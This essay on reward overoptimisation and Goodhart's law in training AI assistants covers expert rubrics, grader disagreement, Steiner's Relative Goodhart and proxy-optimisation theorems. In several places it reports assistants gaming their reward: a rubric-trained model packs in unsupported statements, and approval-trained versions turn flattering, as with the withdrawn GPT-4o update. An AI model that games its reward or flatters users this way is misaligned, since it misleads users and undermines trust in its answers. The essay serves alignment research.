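In medicine, experts have written the criteria themselves. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of answers to health questions, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically about 11 for each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a response can lose points for doing something harmful. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10. A response that meets nine therefore scores zero, rather than the 30% it would get under a simple average.

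*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Nearly all cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians answered yes 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Even with a written criterion, the physicians disagreed almost two-thirds as often as they would have by chance.

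HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both figures between 55% and 75%. Both are below the raw agreement of 77.5%, probably because HealthBench's main measure gives the rarer "no" verdicts equal weight. This is reassuring about the grader, but a grader can match the experts and still leave a good deal of doubt about whether a particular response meets the standard.

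Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular combination of request, response and criterion. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, for only 2.4%. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the request was ambiguous or lacked important information, compared with 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer and more complete requests might therefore reduce disagreement, though problems with the request explained only about 3% of the variation in it. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may be inconsistency of the kind found when raters score the same response again.

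A high score on an expert rubric can also be hard to interpret. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) created HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinical work, and had physicians attempt the same tasks with web access and no time limit. The best AI system outscored them, but the total score can't show whether it gave better answers or covered the kinds of points that rubrics list more thoroughly.

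OpenAI took a different approach for office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work they had done. One accounting task is to prepare a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

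The researchers counted two experts' verdicts as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie, and no agreement if they picked opposite winners. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts, and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. The grader did worse on the output of OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because language models tend to rate their own output higher. When more experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put its work ahead.

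Some of this disagreement may come from experts weighing strengths differently. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two experts could notice the same strengths and still choose differently. A written rubric might reduce the disagreement but wouldn't eliminate it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three small commercial models as judges on GDPval tasks, with a rubric for each task. Any two models gave exactly the same verdict only 72.3% to 77.2% of the time.

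### When more than one verdict is defensible

Researchers usually validate an automated grader by counting how often it matches human verdicts. This can be misleading if a criterion has several reasonable readings. Guerdan and colleagues, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable, instead of making them choose one.

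For example, the brisk reply might open with "That sounds hard" and go straight to a draft. Ten raters judging whether it acknowledges how the user feels might all think that "yes" and "partly" are defensible and "no" is not. When they have to choose one, seven might say "yes" and three "partly". We can then compare a grader that always answers "partly" with one that answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half.

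| Grader | Matches the raters' forced choices | Gives a verdict the raters accept |
|---|---|---|
| Always "partly" | 30% | 100% |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | 35% | 50% |

The usual test would select the second grader, although half of its verdicts are ones that every rater rejects.

Accepting several verdicts tests graders more fairly, but it doesn't give training a single reward. On this criterion, a verdict of "yes" earns a full point and "partly" earns half a point, and over thousands of responses that difference could teach an assistant to offer more or less sympathy. Someone has to choose a reading, and if the raters are right that both are defensible, the text of the criterion doesn't determine which one to choose.

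### Training an assistant on a rubric

Weng and colleagues trained several assistants on their combined reward and had three non-expert raters check one of them. The raters compared 150 pairs of responses without knowing which came from the trained model and which from the original.

| Rater | Preferred trained model | Tie | Preferred original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 |
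| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 |

All three raters favoured the trained model, choosing it 83% to 85% of the time when they picked a winner. They differed mainly in how often they called a tie, which the third rater did for nearly half the pairs. The instructions listed qualities to consider, such as completeness and coherence, but let the raters decide when one response was "clearly better".

This is encouraging evidence that people can like the results of training on explicit criteria, but it is limited because the original model was small and had plenty of room to improve. The reward also included the overall mark for much of the training, so the gains can't all be credited to the written criteria.

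Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, isolated the effect of a rubric by training versions of one small model on different rewards. Their rubrics list the information a good answer should include. They separately measure what they call grounding, the share of answers that contain no unsupported or contradicted statement.

| Reward used in training | Rubric coverage (0 to 1) | Fully grounded answers | Factual sentences per answer |
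|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.459 | 21.4% | 16.0 |
| Rubric only | 0.546 | 9.7% | 36.0 |
| Grounding only | 0.334 | 41.2% | 11.7 |
| Both, plus a small preference score | 0.499 | 27.3% | 24.9 |

The model trained on the rubric alone covered more of the listed points, but it wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, and its answers were less than half as likely to be free of unsupported ones. If the rubric is the gold reward, this training succeeded. It counts as overoptimisation only by a standard that includes accuracy, which the rubric left out.

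The natural remedy is to add accuracy to the standard, as the combined reward did, and this improved on the original model in both respects. But somebody first had to notice the omission, using a standard they had not yet written down, and then decide how much accuracy should count. Wang and colleagues gave grounding 50% of the weight, coverage 40% and the preference score 10%. With other weights, a different balance between length and care would have counted as best.

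### Preferences that criteria miss

A long enough list of criteria might leave nothing out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of people's preferences such lists can capture in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements came from existing sources, such as votes for jokes on Reddit, decisions to accept academic papers, and literary awards.

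The researchers compared two models for predicting which texts people favoured. Language models and simple programs scored each text on a set of criteria, such as whether a story could be read aloud without stumbling. The first model used only these scores. The second also used the text itself and was trained directly on people's judgements. If the second model predicts better, the judgements follow some pattern in the texts that the criteria don't capture.

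The measure of success was the chance that a model ranks a text people favoured above one they did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on Reddit stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria accounted for 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 lead over guessing, or about 57%.

An obvious worry is that the researchers missed some good criteria. They had several algorithms search for more, and estimated what remained from how often the search still found new ones, much as ecologists estimate how many species they have yet to see. If the last round improved the predictions by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the estimated gain from all further rounds is

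G × μ / (1 − μ)

If G were 0.004 and μ were 0.2, further searching would add only about 0.001. For the Reddit stories, the score levelled off at about 0.668 as the list grew, well below the full model's score.

The full model might also have been using clues unrelated to quality, such as signs of when someone posted a story. Correcting for these clues lowered its score towards 0.73, which narrowed the gap considerably but didn't close it.

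Overall, criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though less in some individual tasks. In humour, fiction and academic peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. Criteria matched the full model on lists of the best stories chosen by editors or judges, but not on stories rated by crowds. The taste of a few selectors may be easier to write down than what thousands of readers like.

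Two annotators examined texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. Many were clearly written, had a twist or contained a new idea. These qualities are hard to describe precisely enough for a grader, and novelty also depends on what else people have read.

The study may underestimate how much criteria can capture, because no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for it. Spangher and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. A pattern in votes or citations may reflect popularity as much as quality.

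Still, the gap affects which texts a scorer selects. When the two models picked different stories from the same group, the full model picked the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria model did. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

The paper goes further and reports that putting a preference into words shifts it away from its unstated part, by analogy with Goodhart's law. The evidence for this is weaker. Both models ranked texts that language models had generated, along with some human-written ones. On average, the full model's top-ranked text came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked text came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. The criteria model's top-ranked story about a necromancer was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the full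 model's was a first-person account with no dialogue.

This suggests that selecting by criteria could pass over stories readers would like. But nobody asked readers about the generated texts, and the researchers did not train an assistant on either model's scores. The asymmetry is also partly built in, because the information available to the full model includes how a text does on the criteria as well as what the criteria omit. The experiment compares two scorers and does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

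### Specifications of behaviour

The broadest written standards are developers' general descriptions of how their assistants should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec helped OpenAI decide that its GPT-4o update had been a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. It justifies the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* by arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

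Values this broad can apply to almost any request, but they can also conflict. Respect for human agency seems to favour the brisk reply, since the user is an adult who is free to write to anyone. Care may favour the warm one, since the user could regret a letter written a week after the separation. Two graders could both apply the document conscientiously and reward different replies because one gives more weight to agency and the other to care.

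OpenAI could add a rule that assistants should suggest waiting before contacting a former partner. Graders would then have to decide whether it covers a letter about returning keys, or a user who has already waited a month. More rules would settle some cases but create new ones. Spangher and colleagues connect this problem to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a rule does not contain its own interpretation, and that its correct use depends on the practice of a community.

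They also cite food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Peer review among the inspectors, rather than more rules, reduced the disagreement, presumably because they came to read the code in a similar way. Developers could train graders together in the same way, or name a final interpreter, as many countries do with a constitutional court. Either would make the gold reward more definite, but it would then depend on a particular group's reading of the document as well as the document itself.

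### Conformity and correctness

Graders can use a written standard to determine whether a response conforms to it, at least where competent graders read it the same way. If the standard sets a limit of 200 words, a 300-word reply breaks it even if people like the reply. Researchers can then measure a proxy against the standard and show that an assistant now follows the standard less well. This is an advantage over a gold model, whose scores nobody can check against a text.

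But a response can conform to the standard even if the standard is wrong. A critic could accept every verdict in the rubric for the letter and still argue that offering wording deserves more weight than helping the user decide. The developer might reply that users prefer responses that score well, that experts approve of them, or that people are glad of them a year later. Each reply relies on another gold reward to justify the written standard, so it has that reward's problems too.

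The developer might instead say that the standard is a decision about what kind of assistant to build. A developer can decide whether the assistant uses emoji this way, just as a newspaper decides its spelling. But this is a poor answer when a user asks whether to write to a former partner, because the developer can't make waiting a month good advice by putting it in a rubric.

Users have a better claim to set the standard for their own requests. Someone who asks for three plain sentences to send to a grieving colleague has written a short specification, and a page of consolation doesn't meet it. But few people who ask for advice or a poem could list in advance everything they want from it, and some ask because they don't yet know what they want.

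## Whether the comparison survives without a true reward

Every candidate for the gold reward suits some requests and fails on others. Yet people say that the reward for OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update diverged from what people wanted. If there was no single thing that people wanted, the complaint must mean something else.

The comparison may survive without a true reward, because Goodhart's original remark was about statistical regularities, and a regularity between two measures can collapse even if neither is the true reward. Suppose experts used to prefer the answers with the most thumbs-up ratings, but no longer do once an assistant trains on those ratings. Researchers can measure both the ratings and the experts' preferences and see that they no longer agree, without deciding which of them shows how good the answers really are.

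### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays about AI systems that learn what people value, Charlie Steiner argues in five steps that comparisons of this kind are the only ones available.

1. The usual warning about Goodhart's law compares the values an AI system pursues with a person's true values.
2. A person is a physical system, and nothing in it is labelled as their values. To say what someone values, an observer has to decide what counts as the person, which situations to look at, how to read values off behaviour, how to settle conflicts, and how to extend the result to new situations.
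3. Different decisions give different values, and no set of decisions is privileged.
4. So we can compare one inferred set of values only with other inferred sets.
5. So the warning should be about one inferred set moving away from others that we also find reasonable.

Steiner calls the usual warning "Absolute Goodhart" and the revised one "Relative Goodhart". Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes, which supports the second step.

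The two versions agree on simple failures. If someone trains a program to win a boat race and the boat crashes and catches fire, the program has failed on every reasonable account of what they wanted. The versions differ more when reasonable accounts conflict. Steiner imagines an AI system that settles every close moral question by choosing whichever answer leads to the most paperclips. Each choice might be defensible on its own, but most people would object to how the system makes them.

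Steiner also thinks the relative version gives different advice about unfamiliar situations. Suppose an AI system has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model is true and each is equally likely, the expected rating is 101.8 and the person should try the meal. Steiner would avoid the meal, because when the models disagree this much, the idea that the person has a preference probably no longer applies.

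That advice seems sensible, but it does not require giving up true values. Someone who believes in them could also refuse the meal, because the most extreme of many estimates is usually an overestimate. The advice is also limited in practice because, as a reader points out in the discussion of *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in Steiner's series, sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technology.

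A reader of the opening essay made a more basic objection, that Steiner shows only that a person's values are hard to infer. Historians dating a battle must decide which documents to trust, and different decisions may give different dates, but the battle still took place on a particular day. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no set of decisions is privileged, which the difficulty of inference doesn't establish.

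The claim is more convincing for some requests than for others. It fits someone whose choice between the tender poem and the funny one depends on whether they discovered elegies or comic verse first, but not someone who likes an answer only because they wrongly believe its references are real. Steiner replied to the objection by saying that the main target was the habit of assuming that people have true values and scoring an AI system against them. For Steiner, the open question is how to describe misalignment formally without a unique standard.

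The same reader also argued that the warning holds even if true values don't exist. Goodhart's law shows that proxies are dangerous even in the favourable case where there is a right answer. Without one, the difficulty should be at least as great.

If open-ended assistant behaviour has no true value to measure against, a proof that optimisation lowers true value carries over only if it works for any standard that meets its conditions. It then applies separately to each reasonable standard that meets them, and none of these has to be the true one.

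### How much has to be fixed

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses proofs of this kind. The proofs start from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In this model, a true utility function gives each state of the world a number for how good it is, based on many features, and the proxy includes only some of those features.

Neth's example has two features, happiness and beauty, but they could equally be encouragement (x) and candour (y) in an assistant's answers. Neither can fall below zero, and they compete for limited resources, so that

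2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Suppose true utility is encouragement plus candour, and the proxy is encouragement alone. The assistant starts with 3 of each, for a true utility of 6. Maximising the proxy raises encouragement to about 4.25 and lowers candour to 0, so true utility falls to about 4.25. The highest possible true utility is about 6.64, with 3.32 of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens generally in their model. If the features compete for resources and optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Whether this is bad depends on a further condition, and Neth compares three such conditions, which differ in how much they require us to fix about the true utility function.

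| Condition | Roughly what it requires | What has to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Optimisation could do unlimited damage if the omitted features could fall far enough | Utility up to rescaling |
| Actual Balance | Some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present | Only which states are better than which |
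| Minimal Balance | No best possible state has every omitted feature at its minimum | Only which states are best |

Rescaling means multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Compactness therefore allows a family of utility functions that differ only in their unit and zero point. The other two conditions require even less. Under Actual Balance, researchers don't have to say how much better one answer is than another.

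Neth prefers Actual Balance because it explains why optimisation can leave things worse than at the start. But it doesn't always hold. If the assistant starts with only 2 of each feature, for example, the same optimisation raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The proofs also describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon things start to get worse.

These results require much less than a unique true reward, but they don't cover disagreement between people about how to rank answers. If one reader prefers the tender poem and another the funny one, no rescaling turns the first reader's utility function into the second's. The results can still apply to each reader separately if that reader's ranking meets the condition.

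In the example with encouragement and candour, suppose people disagree about how much each quality matters, and let w be the share of the weight that someone gives to encouragement. The starting state is worth 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3 to everyone, while the final state is worth 4.25w. Anyone who gives encouragement less than about 71% of the weight will therefore think the optimised assistant is worse. People with weights of 20% and 60% rank many answers differently, but they agree that the assistant got worse. Someone with a weight of 80% disagrees, because for them the value rises from 3 to 3.4.

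### Theorems about a reward that nobody observes

Other theory papers assume a single gold reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, define it as a reward that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. They prove a result about reward ensembles, in which developers train several proxies and average their scores. If the proxies are independent and correct on average, then as more are added, an assistant trained on the average will score closer on the gold reward to one trained on the gold reward directly. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of proxies, so it would be about a fifth as large with 100 proxies as with 4.

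If the user has no settled preference between two poems, nothing fits the definition of the gold reward for that pair. The theorem's mathematics still works if researchers substitute something else, and they could use the average score that infinitely many proxies would give if trained in the same way. The proxies are then correct on average by definition, just as errors cancel by definition in classical test theory. Under this reading, the theorem shows that an ensemble removes random differences between training runs, but it doesn't show that the average score is a good measure of a poem's quality.

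The substitution also shows that an ensemble can't correct a bias that all its proxies share. If every proxy overrates flattery by 5 points, so does the average of a thousand proxies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work. Someone who believes in a true reward would call the 5 points an error, but someone who doesn't can still say that the ensemble gives flattery 5 points more than experts do, if that is what they find.

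Another of the paper's theorems needs no privileged reward at all. Suppose developers train an assistant as well as possible on a reward r, with a penalty of strength λ on its KL distance from the original model. For any other reward r′, the average change in r′ is

change in r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/λ) / average of exp(r/λ))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance and the average are both taken over the original model's responses to a given prompt. According to the formula, training on r raises r′ to the extent that the responses that score highest on r also score well on r′.

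Suppose the original model gives the warm reply about the letter half the time and the brisk reply the other half. The proxy reward is 1 point higher for the warm reply, and λ is 1. After training, the assistant gives the warm reply about 73% of the time. The average rating rises by 2.3 points for a therapist who rates the warm reply 10 points higher, and falls by 2.3 points for a friend who rates the brisk reply 10 points higher. The theorem holds for both of them, whether or not either is right.

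### Thermometers without a true temperature

The early history of thermometers suggests that people can improve a measure before they have anything true to check it against. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, compares thermometers filled with different liquids, all marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water thermometer 26. To know which was right, scientists needed to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but they couldn't find that out without a thermometer they already trusted.

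In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and the chemist John Dalton and others disputed this.

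In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test that needed no theory of heat, which was whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, so Regnault used only these for temperatures above 100 degrees. Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct.

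Researchers can test a rating procedure in the same way. They can have new raters judge the same responses, or change the order of the responses, and see whether the averages stay the same. If one group of raters prefers the brisk reply and a second group, recruited like the first, prefers the warm one by just as much, the procedure isn't measuring anything stable. Researchers can then reject it or collect more ratings without knowing which reply is better.

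In one respect, the test works less well for ratings than for thermometers, because people can disagree about which changes should make no difference. Nobody thinks the type of glass in a thermometer affects how hot the water is, so if different types give different readings, the difference must be an error. But if raters change their minds when the instructions tell them to consider how the user will feel in a month, one researcher may conclude that the procedure is unstable, and another that the raters were answering two different questions.

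Consistency is also much too easy to achieve. A program that scores every poem by its number of words is perfectly consistent. So is a thermometer painted to read 20 degrees, but scientists could reject that one because its reading doesn't change in ice or boiling water. Even these reference points took work to establish, because water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 degrees before it boiled. Rating procedures have a few reference points too. For example, any sensible procedure should put a response that just repeats "Javascript" near the bottom, but there are hardly any reference points that would help in comparing two competent poems.

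A bigger difference is that Regnault could assume that water has only one temperature in a given situation, an assumption Chang calls the principle of single value. The NYU notes raise the question of what would have happened if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed with one another. This could realistically happen with ratings, since expert and general readers of fiction could each give stable averages but favour different stories. No similar principle implies that one group must be wrong.

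Lord Kelvin later used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature scale, and his experiments with James Joule helped connect it to real gas thermometers. There is no comparable theory of what makes advice or a poem good.

Finally, training changes an assistant's behaviour in whatever ways raise its reward, whereas water doesn't change its behaviour to get a higher reading. Two rating procedures that agree about the original model may therefore disagree about the trained one, so researchers have to check again on the trained assistant's responses.

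Even physical measurement doesn't always assume a single true value. JCGM's *true quantity value*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, describes an approach in which a quantity has a set of true values because its definition is never complete. For example, a table with a slightly crooked edge has several lengths, depending on where someone measures it, and "the length of the table" doesn't specify which one to use. The entry also describes approaches that do without true values and rely on whether results are compatible with one another. A request for "a poem about leaving home" leaves far more open than the length of a table, so it is unlikely to determine a single ranking of poems.

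### Three versions under four standards

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on users' thumbs-up ratings. Version 1 has had none of this training, version 2 a little, and version 3 a lot. The developer scores each version out of 100 on four standards, using the same large set of requests. The scores are invented, and we assume the differences between them are too large to be due to chance.

| Standard | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
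|---|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs-up | 60 | 68 | 90 |
| Experts | 55 | 58 | 47 |
| Users' rating a month later | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Written standard | 62 | 74 | 66 |

Version 2 beats version 1 on all four standards, so someone who trusts only experts and someone who trusts only users can agree that it is better without settling whose standard is right. Version 2 also wins under any method of combining the four scores that always counts a gain on any standard in an assistant's favour. However, a fifth standard might favour version 1, and version 2 could still be worse at some kinds of request.

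All four scores rose from version 1 to version 2. Version 3 then scored far higher than version 2 on the thumbs-up ratings it was trained on, but lower on the other three measures. This divergence doesn't depend on which measure, if any, is the gold reward.

Whether version 3 is worse than version 2 does depend on the choice of gold reward. If the gold reward is the experts' standard, users' later ratings or the written standard, the developer has overoptimised. If it is the thumbs-up ratings, version 3 is the best of the three versions.

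Deciding by a three-to-one majority of the standards is itself an aggregation rule, and with more versions it could produce a cycle, as votes among raters can. Averaging the scores puts version 2 ahead of version 3, by 66 to 63.75. If the thumbs-up ratings count twice as much as each of the others, version 3 wins by 69 to 66.4. It stays ahead as long as the thumbs-up ratings have more than about 32% of the total weight, and the table doesn't show whether that is too much.

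A better argument is that the rise in thumbs-up ratings is suspect because the developer trained for it. That is a good reason to doubt that higher ratings still predict anything else, such as how satisfied users will be in a month. But if users' approval at the time is the goal in itself, it doesn't need to predict anything. The argument therefore works only for people who already treat the ratings as a stand-in for something else, as most developers probably do.

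| Claim | Standards that support it | Needs a choice of gold reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 is better than version 1 | All four | No, among these four |
| Thumbs-up ratings and the other scores came apart after version 2 | A comparison of all four | No |
| Version 3 is worse than version 2 | All except thumbs-up | Yes |
| Version 3 is worse than version 1 | Experts and later ratings | Yes |
| Version 2 improved by more than 5 points | All except experts | Yes |

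The developer may be able to act without settling all of these questions. Neth suggests optimising a proxy only until true utility starts to fall, which requires knowing the direction of change but not its size. A developer with several standards could decide in advance to stop when scores on most of the standards left out of training start to fall. People who favour experts, later ratings or the written standard could all accept this rule, and it would stop training between versions 2 and 3.

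The rule has practical problems. Neth notes that harm may appear only after a delay, which is a particular problem for ratings that arrive a month later. Someone also has to choose which standards to leave out of training, and a developer who wanted to release version 3 could choose ones whose scores happened to rise.

### The realist objection

A realist, who thinks some responses are better whatever standards people use, can object that this account leaves out the most important fact about version 2, which is that it is better. On this view, four different standards favour it for that reason, just as four witnesses may describe the same car because they all saw it. Without a true reward, the realist would say, the agreement between the standards looks like a coincidence.

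Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, makes an argument of this kind about physics. In the early twentieth century, scientists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, using several methods that relied on different theories. One used the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, and another used the electric charge on drops of oil. The methods gave similar values. Isaac concludes that such agreement is evidence of a stable feature of the world, because methods with different assumptions would not otherwise converge.

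The same reasoning gives some support to realism about assistants, but the evidence is weaker. The four standards are less independent than the physicists' methods, since experts may have drafted the written standard, and users and experts often share a culture. The standards also agree only on which version is better, while the physicists' methods agreed on a number. Isaac's argument depends on that numerical agreement, and he doesn't count ranking alone as measurement.

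Agreement between imperfect standards can still be useful. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU's notes on another part of Chang's book, Wedgwood's critics used standards that were individually no better established than his. The main strength of those standards was that they agreed with one another.

The hardest objection to answer is about which standards to include. A standard that deducts points for every adjective might rank version 2 below version 1. To claim that all reasonable standards favour version 2, we would then have to exclude this one as unreasonable. A realist will say that we can do so only because we already know something about what makes an answer good.

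Steiner answers that people also have preferences about how others should interpret and judge what they want, and hardly anyone wants to be judged by counting adjectives. Steiner admits this is circular, because an observer has to infer those preferences too, but considers the circularity acceptable. It may be no worse than using early thermometers to develop better ones. But the circularity creates a serious problem for the relative view if the preferences themselves change.

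Suppose version 3 is so popular that, after ten years, users no longer mind flattery, experts have grown up with it, and the developer has rewritten its standard to match. All four scores are now high. A realist can say the answers are as bad as ever and everyone has become worse at judging them. Someone who rejects true values can condemn the change by today's standards, but has to admit that people in ten years could condemn today's standards by their own, and that neither group would be mistaken about what is really good. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it is the best reason to want a true reward.

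But wanting a true reward doesn't show that one exists, and believing in one wouldn't tell the developer which generation was right. The realist's case is stronger for some requests than for others. A forged reference is still forged even if people come to like it. If version 3 praises someone for cruelty to a friend, many people would say the praise is wrong in much the same way, although philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements can be true independently of what people value. For the tender poem and the funny one, a realist has to say either that one is better in a way no reader could discover, or that neither is better and the true reward doesn't rank them.
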